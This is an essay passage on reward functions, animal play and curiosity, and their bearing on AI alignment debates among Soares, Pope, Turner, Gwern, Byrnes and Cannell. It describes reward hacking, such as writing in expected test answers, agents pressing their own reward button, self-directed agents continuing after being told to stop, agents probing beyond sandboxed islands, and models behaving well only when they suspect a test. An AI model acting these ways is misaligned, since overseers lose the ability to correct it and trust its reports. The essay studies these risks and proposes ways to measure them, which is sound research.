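We can picture an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms and either whistles or claps in each. What it does has no effect on where it goes next. Let a₁ and a₂ be its total rewards over time for always whistling or always clapping in room A, and b₁ and b₂ the same for room B. The two policies we want are to whistle in A and clap in B, or the reverse. But

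(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

The left side adds up the two policies we want, and the right side adds up the two we don't, which are whistling everywhere and clapping everywhere. Since the totals are equal, the policies on the left can't both be better than the policies on the right. Any reward that makes both policies on the left optimal makes all four optimal.

### Letting reward depend on the past

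Making the reward depend on a memory of the agent's previous action solves the problem of the two rooms. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from the previous one, both of the policies we want earn 1 on every step after the first, and the others earn nothing. The reward that sent the bird from corridor to corridor also uses memory, since it depends on when the bird last took an action.

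Bowling and colleagues give a general version for any goal that satisfies the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each step earns the change in utility that it brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

In this formula, h is the history up to now and t is the step the agent has just taken. When we add up the rewards, everything cancels except the final utility minus the starting utility, so an agent that maximises total reward also maximises utility. However, Bowling and colleagues note that the agent may need a perfect memory of its whole life to compute the reward.

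A reward of this kind also predicts very little. Suppose we watch the agent in the two rooms for ten steps. With two actions to choose from at each step, it could produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences. If its reward depends only on the room and the action, and one policy is better than all the others, it will always do the same thing in the same room. That allows only four sequences, and any of the other 1,020 would prove us wrong. If the reward can depend on the whole history, then for any of the 1,024 sequences there is a reward function that makes it the best one, so nothing the agent does could count against our explanation.

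Some fixed reward function will fit almost any monkey, mouse or language model, so finding one shows little. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the function doesn't even need to depend on the agent's history if the agent always does the same thing in the same state. It is more useful to ask how little history a function can use and still fit the behavior. A reward for novelty needs only a record of where the agent has been, and it already rules out an agent that prefers familiar places.

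The experiments on play after isolation show how to use this test. Under the simplest rule, the reward for play depends only on how long a rat has been alone, so rats isolated for the same time should play about equally. But males from complex housing and males from standard cages played different amounts after the same time alone. The rule therefore needs at least one more input, such as the rat's upbringing, unless housing changed something else, such as how well the rats play. Each extra input makes the rule easier to fit to old results, so the expanded rule should also have to predict a new one.

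### Where does an animal's reward come from?

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, raise a different objection, which they call the reward paradox. In a video game, a program awards points, but nothing in a forest does. The taste of an apple reaches an animal as a sensation, like the colour of the sky, and the animal has to work out its value.

They suggest a modern version of Hull's theory, in which an animal compares its present condition with a desired one, called a setpoint. Its reward for an action is the amount by which the action brings it closer to the setpoint:

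R = distance before − distance after

For example, an animal that is short of 3 units of food and 4 units of water is at a straight-line distance of √(3² + 4²), or 5, from its setpoint. A unit of water would reduce this distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food would reduce it only to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal drinks first. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same unit of food would give a reward of 1.

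Juechems and Summerfield think that people also form setpoints for things like money, health and a career. A student who decides to become a lawyer can judge each choice by whether it brings her closer to that goal, without comparing every future she might have. They acknowledge that setpoints aren't the whole explanation, because animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Curiosity is also hard to explain with setpoints, because it isn't obvious what a curious animal's setpoint would be.

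The usual reply to the paradox is that evolution designed the reward function, and that nobody outside the animal needs to deliver rewards. Barto stresses that in reinforcement learning the "environment" includes the animal's body and most of its brain. The setpoint formula could itself be a fixed reward function, because it calculates a number from the animal's needs using a rule that stays the same as long as the setpoints don't move.

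Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution supplied mechanisms for needs like hunger and fatigue. They are less convinced that it did so for moods and moral beliefs, such as those that make a hamburger worthless to a committed vegetarian. A moral belief can still count as part of a person's environment under the theory, strange as that seems, because it only has to lie outside the component that learns from reward.

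Setpoints that people acquire are a harder problem. When someone becomes a vegetarian at thirty, her reward function may have changed, or an older and more general rule may be responding to her new beliefs. If the general rule can draw on her whole history, we can't tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is right. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) makes the related point that even if the reward hypothesis holds for people, it isn't obvious on what basis our bodies generate the reward signal.

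*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* suggests that reward functions could evolve inside the brain during a single life. Patterns of neural activity would copy themselves with variations, and the more successful ones would spread. If some of these patterns act as reward functions, an animal's reward function isn't fixed. The paper describes these mechanisms as hypothetical.

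Critics from the enactive tradition go further. They hold that minds exist only through a body's active dealings with its surroundings, and that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) apply this view to artificial agents. A reinforcement learning agent can estimate how well it is doing over time, but its standard of success comes from a reward function that someone else wrote. They think intrinsic rewards such as learning progress reduce this dependence but do not remove it. Sutton's involvement is notable because he proposed the reward hypothesis.

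A defender of reward can answer that animals don't choose their standards either, since a rat didn't decide that play would be rewarding any more than the Atari agents decided to be curious. But a rat that fails to look after itself dies, while the Atari agents can stare at a television forever without harm. Rafiee and Sutton admit that they haven't yet made their ideas testable, and they leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Belikov's planned experiment, with agents that weaken without food, would test a modest version of these ideas.

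## What self-generated drives mean for AI alignment

A rat will work for the chance to play without any interest in how many descendants it leaves. It inherited a motive to play that probably went along with fitness in its ancestors. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. People who work on it disagree about whether trained AI will drift from those goals in the same way, and about whether advanced AI would be curious or playful.

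### Three layers

The comparison with evolution has three layers: what selection favoured, what the organism finds rewarding, and what it comes to pursue. Any two can differ. Sweetness used to be a good sign of ripe fruit, but people also like sugar-free gum, which does almost nothing for their reproductive fitness. And someone who loves sweets may give them up to train for a marathon.

It isn't obvious which layer the reward used in AI training belongs to. The table shows the two usual answers.

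| Layer | Animal | AI, if training is like evolution | AI, if training is like one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outer process favours | Leaving descendants | High reward in training | What the developers want |
| What the learner finds rewarding | Food, company, play | Drives that form inside the model | The training reward |
| What the learner comes to pursue | Particular foods, friends and projects | Plans that serve those drives | Goals that form inside the model |

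Much of the argument is about which of the last two columns is right.

### Human drives as a warning

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the first of these two readings in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why we shouldn't be hopeful, given that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help, he answered with the same analogy to human evolution.

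Contraception is the standard example of how a drive can stop leading to the outcome it used to produce. For most of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children, so nobody could have told from people's behaviour whether they wanted sex or children. Once reliable contraception let people have sex without having children, many did. An AI could likewise be helpful throughout training because its drives happen to lead to helpful behaviour there, then act differently once it has more options. Soares expects that a powerful AI with no concern for people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and that people would tend to die as a side effect.

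The example shows that strong selection for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another, but not how often this happens or whether gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, would do the same.

### Does evolution resemble training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is not evidence for a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and alignment techniques stop working. People who predict it often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

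Pope attributes the rapid growth in human abilities to the accumulation of culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and evolution takes only one small step per generation. If a human brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates for each evolutionary step. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't train billions of learners only to delete them, so Pope thinks AI has no similar gain to make from preserving lost learning.

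Pope also rejects the contraception example, because each person today learns from birth in the modern world, not in the ancestral environment. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets a new situation.

This is a good reply to the "training is like evolution" column, but a weaker one to the other column. Developers still have to choose a reward, and that reward can still differ from what they wanted, as it did when Metoyer gave agents a shortcut to their reward. Agents that keep notes also complicate Pope's argument, because they keep learning after training ends. The files that the island agents kept between sessions are a little like culture, though thirty hours of notes involve far less learning than a billion updates.

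*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution has no bearing on AI forecasts. If we could not use a past event with a known cause as evidence about events with different causes, we would have to give up most arguments from historical comparison. The biology is also messier than Pope suggests, since many animals teach their young and beavers pass their dams on to their offspring.

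*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the warning on other grounds. It argues that human intelligence greatly increased human fitness, and that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because it could also mean that this kind of intelligence rarely evolves. But the point about fitness is fair, since humans are very numerous even though few of them care about spreading their genes. Whether that counts as successful alignment depends on whether we judge it by how the genes have done so far or by people's willingness to protect them when that means giving up something they want.

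### Reward that shapes without becoming the aim

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward doesn't usually become what a trained agent wants. When an agent gets a reward, training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins when it does this, so the reward makes it better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to put it away, but doesn't in itself make it want the button pressed.

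The robot may later learn how the button works. If it presses the button itself, it will train itself to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. A robot that cares about clean rooms can foresee this and has a reason to leave the button alone. By Turner's definition, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Checking for this preference is similar to the test with a shortcut, which would be hard to run on a rat.

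Turner and Soares both argue from the fact that selection for fitness didn't produce animals that aim at fitness. Soares concludes that developers may not get the goals they train for, while Turner concludes that training on reward needn't produce an agent obsessed with reward. Both can be right, but we can't tell from either argument what the agent will want instead.

The argument also depends on the method of training. Turner mainly considers training that adjusts an agent's policy directly, without any search for the plan with the most reward. He accepts that some agents, such as an idealised planner built to maximise reward, would aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement between Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the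 disagreement.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He had assumed that an agent early in training would have no concept of reward, so training could hardly strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model learns about reward from its pretraining text, before reinforcement learning starts. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the cheating that people often call reward hacking, such as writing in the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. A model that cheats in this way may be trying to pass the test without trying to get reward.

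### Does a capable mind need curiosity?

Soares separates three things that people often confuse: doing what curiosity makes people do, having a drive like human curiosity, and valuing curiosity as an end. An AI pursuing difficult goals will have to notice and investigate surprises. It could do so because it calculates that the information will be useful, just as an AI fetching coffee could avoid traffic without fearing death, because it can't get the coffee if a truck hits it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that human curiosity is complicated. People look forward to the enjoyment of finding out, and may even feel fond of a raccoon they see fiddling with a sealed container.

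In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that agents become curious only if their world contains surprises worth learning about, and if they remember what they learn and live long enough to use it. A group of robots that share everything they learn could explore without any individual being curious. Each robot could appear fanatical, committing completely to one theory of the world and acting on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, while the others learned from the result.

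Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees that a capable agent can explore as a means to an end, as people do when they read a boring book for information they need. But he expects developers to include a curiosity term in the reward function, because an agent in a complicated world will probably learn badly without one. Once the agent is intelligent enough to see why information is useful, developers might be able to remove the term. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need a special drive to protect its queen, because it can learn when losing the queen is bad.

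Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, goes further than Byrnes and considers curiosity and empowerment the primary human drives. He thinks a generally intelligent AI could hardly do without them, since the real world rarely provides a score. In his account, babies start with a general drive to keep their options open, and come to fear death only once they understand that it would end all of them.

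Soares and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because Soares describes what a mind needs once it is capable, while Byrnes is mostly concerned with how it becomes capable. Gwern and Cannell disagree more sharply about whether anything can replace an intrinsic reward during learning. Gwern suggests human data, simulation, or a large fleet of robots that share their experience. Language models partly support his view, since their initial training rewards only predicting text. However, the people who wrote the text were curious, so the models may have benefited indirectly from that curiosity.

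### A means that becomes an end

A built-in curiosity term could be dangerous even if it is useful. Byrnes imagines an AI that cares about him but also wonders how people behave when they are on fire, and so hesitates to save him. An AI that explored only to benefit people would not have this conflict.

Suppose a repair robot can take apart a working machine to see how it is made. The expected damage reduces the robot's reward by 1, but if it will later repair similar machines, the knowledge adds 3. A robot without curiosity gains 2, so it takes the machine apart. If the machine is the last of its kind, the knowledge adds nothing, so that robot leaves it alone. A robot with an extra curiosity reward of 2 takes it apart anyway, for a net gain of 1. The two robots behave identically as long as the information is useful, so tests on common machines wouldn't distinguish them.

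Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which is that reward functions often mix the ends people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means to those ends. A curiosity reward is a deliberate example, as was the forager's reward for opening boxes.

Removing the curiosity term later might not solve the problem. If Turner is right that reward shapes an agent's interests, those interests will already be in the network when developers remove the term. Further training without it might weaken them, but the developers would have to check whether it had.

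### Would advanced AI play, or share human values?

Gwern thinks play exists because kittens can't inherit an adult cat's skills. Each kitten has to learn to pounce, and it is better to make mistakes before it has to hunt for its own food. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and adjust to its new body in a few seconds or minutes. He makes a similar argument about sleep. If dreams improve the brain's model of the world, for example, a server could do that work while the robot stayed awake.

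Mallpress and Špinka's model supports this argument about play. If the young animal has full ability from the start, it has nothing to learn from play. Play is then no safer than foraging, and it uses energy, whereas foraging supplies it, so the animal should never play.

But copying only helps with what somebody has already learned. The coding agents all started with the same trained model, and each still had to find out for itself how the island worked. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their discoveries and beliefs, which might have saved agent 12 from its mistake about jumping. One agent's exploration could then serve for all of them, much as Gwern predicts, although a convincing false belief might spread just as easily.

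Cannell thinks much of animal play follows from empowerment, the drive to keep one's options open. His cat, for example, runs from his dog because it has few options when the dog pins it down. Byrnes replies that this explains why the cat runs, but not why two resting animals start a play fight whose benefit may be years away. For rats, the evidence favours Byrnes, because they play-fight even after early isolation or without a cortex. If rough-and-tumble play depends on specific inherited circuits, an AI has no obvious reason to develop the same desire on its own, though it could still learn to act playfully from human writing.

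Even an AI that shared human curiosity might share little else. Byrnes thinks drives such as revenge, fairness and affection come from particular brain circuits that developers could leave out of an otherwise very capable AI. They could also add drives no human has, such as a direct reward whenever a certain bank balance goes up. Cannell is more optimistic about longer-term goals. He thinks people mostly learn these from their culture, so an AI that learned from the same culture would be unlikely to have truly alien ones. But he agrees that curiosity and empowerment are unsafe by themselves and that developers should add something like empathy. Soares doubts that curiosity would even make an AI want to keep people around, because there are more efficient ways to satisfy curiosity.

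### Discovery and instructions

Developers have a practical reason to let agents direct themselves, because an agent that does only what its designers think of will rarely discover what they have overlooked. The island agents made such a discovery when they threw cubes in mid-jump. But a self-directed agent may also choose to continue when someone tells it to stop.

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and warn that developing play on its own could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the risks of highly autonomous agents. They think an agent should be able to explore where that is appropriate and follow instructions strictly where it isn't, such as when it controls a car on the road or a robot in a factory. They propose contained playgrounds, and their own software isolates each agent and records everything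 it does so people can replay a run.

The isolation was necessary even for this small study, because agents in early trials had looked beyond their own islands. A playground also stops containing an agent once the agent leaves. If the agent takes its memory to a new job, it takes its habits and mistakes too, so somebody should inspect the files first. Inspection gets harder with time, since the island agents' files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything.

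Recent experiments on open-ended agents provide mixed evidence about the risks. Szeider's 2025 agents did nothing alarming, but they had few ways to cause trouble. The creative populations in the 2026 *TerraLingua* simulation died out more because of poor judgement than disobedience. Containment would limit that kind of damage but not prevent it.

### Does free time predict work?

If an agent's behaviour without a task predicted its behaviour with one, developers could watch it in a playground before trusting it with anything important. The same model produces both, which is some reason to expect a connection. Claude Opus 4's spiritual language, for example, appeared in some safety tests as well as in free conversation. Agent 12 never stood on a hill in its thirty free hours, and it didn't climb one in the later tests either, even when the task was to put objects on the Spire.

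Both examples are about habits and beliefs. They don't show that an agent that respects limits in its free time will respect them when breaking them would help it finish a task. The pressure to succeed at a task may be what leads an agent to cheat. Results from animals are not encouraging either, since play fighting in young meerkats didn't predict which of them became dominant.

A study could measure both kinds of behaviour in the same agents. Each agent would first spend ten hours in a contained world with no task, under several differently worded prompts. Observers would count how often it tried to open files it wasn't permitted to read, and record whether it rigged its own checks and whether it stopped a project when asked. The agent would then move to a different world and do several jobs, each with a built-in conflict. In one job, an interesting machine might be off limits. In another,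 the agent might be able to pass the final test without doing the work. A second group of observers, who hadn't seen the free period, would count the violations.

The free period would be useful only if it improved on predictions from ordinary tests with tasks, so the study should include those tests too. The researchers should also erase the memory files of half the agents before the jobs begin. If free behaviour predicted violations only in agents that kept their files, the cause would probably be in the files, where people can find and correct it. If it predicted violations equally well in both groups, the cause would more likely be in the model.

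The study would need about 29 different models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between free behaviour and violations, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Thirty runs of one model wouldn't be enough, because they could show only how runs of that model differ. Versions saved at different stages of training could make up some of the number, though they wouldn't be fully independent. Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle, since Cloos and colleagues estimate that they spent about $8,000 on model fees for all their runs.

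An agent that suspects it is being tested, as some of the early island agents did, is harder to evaluate. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would behave well in both halves of the study, and that good behavior might not carry over to real work. The researchers would therefore also have to compare their predictions with records of what the same models did in ordinary use.
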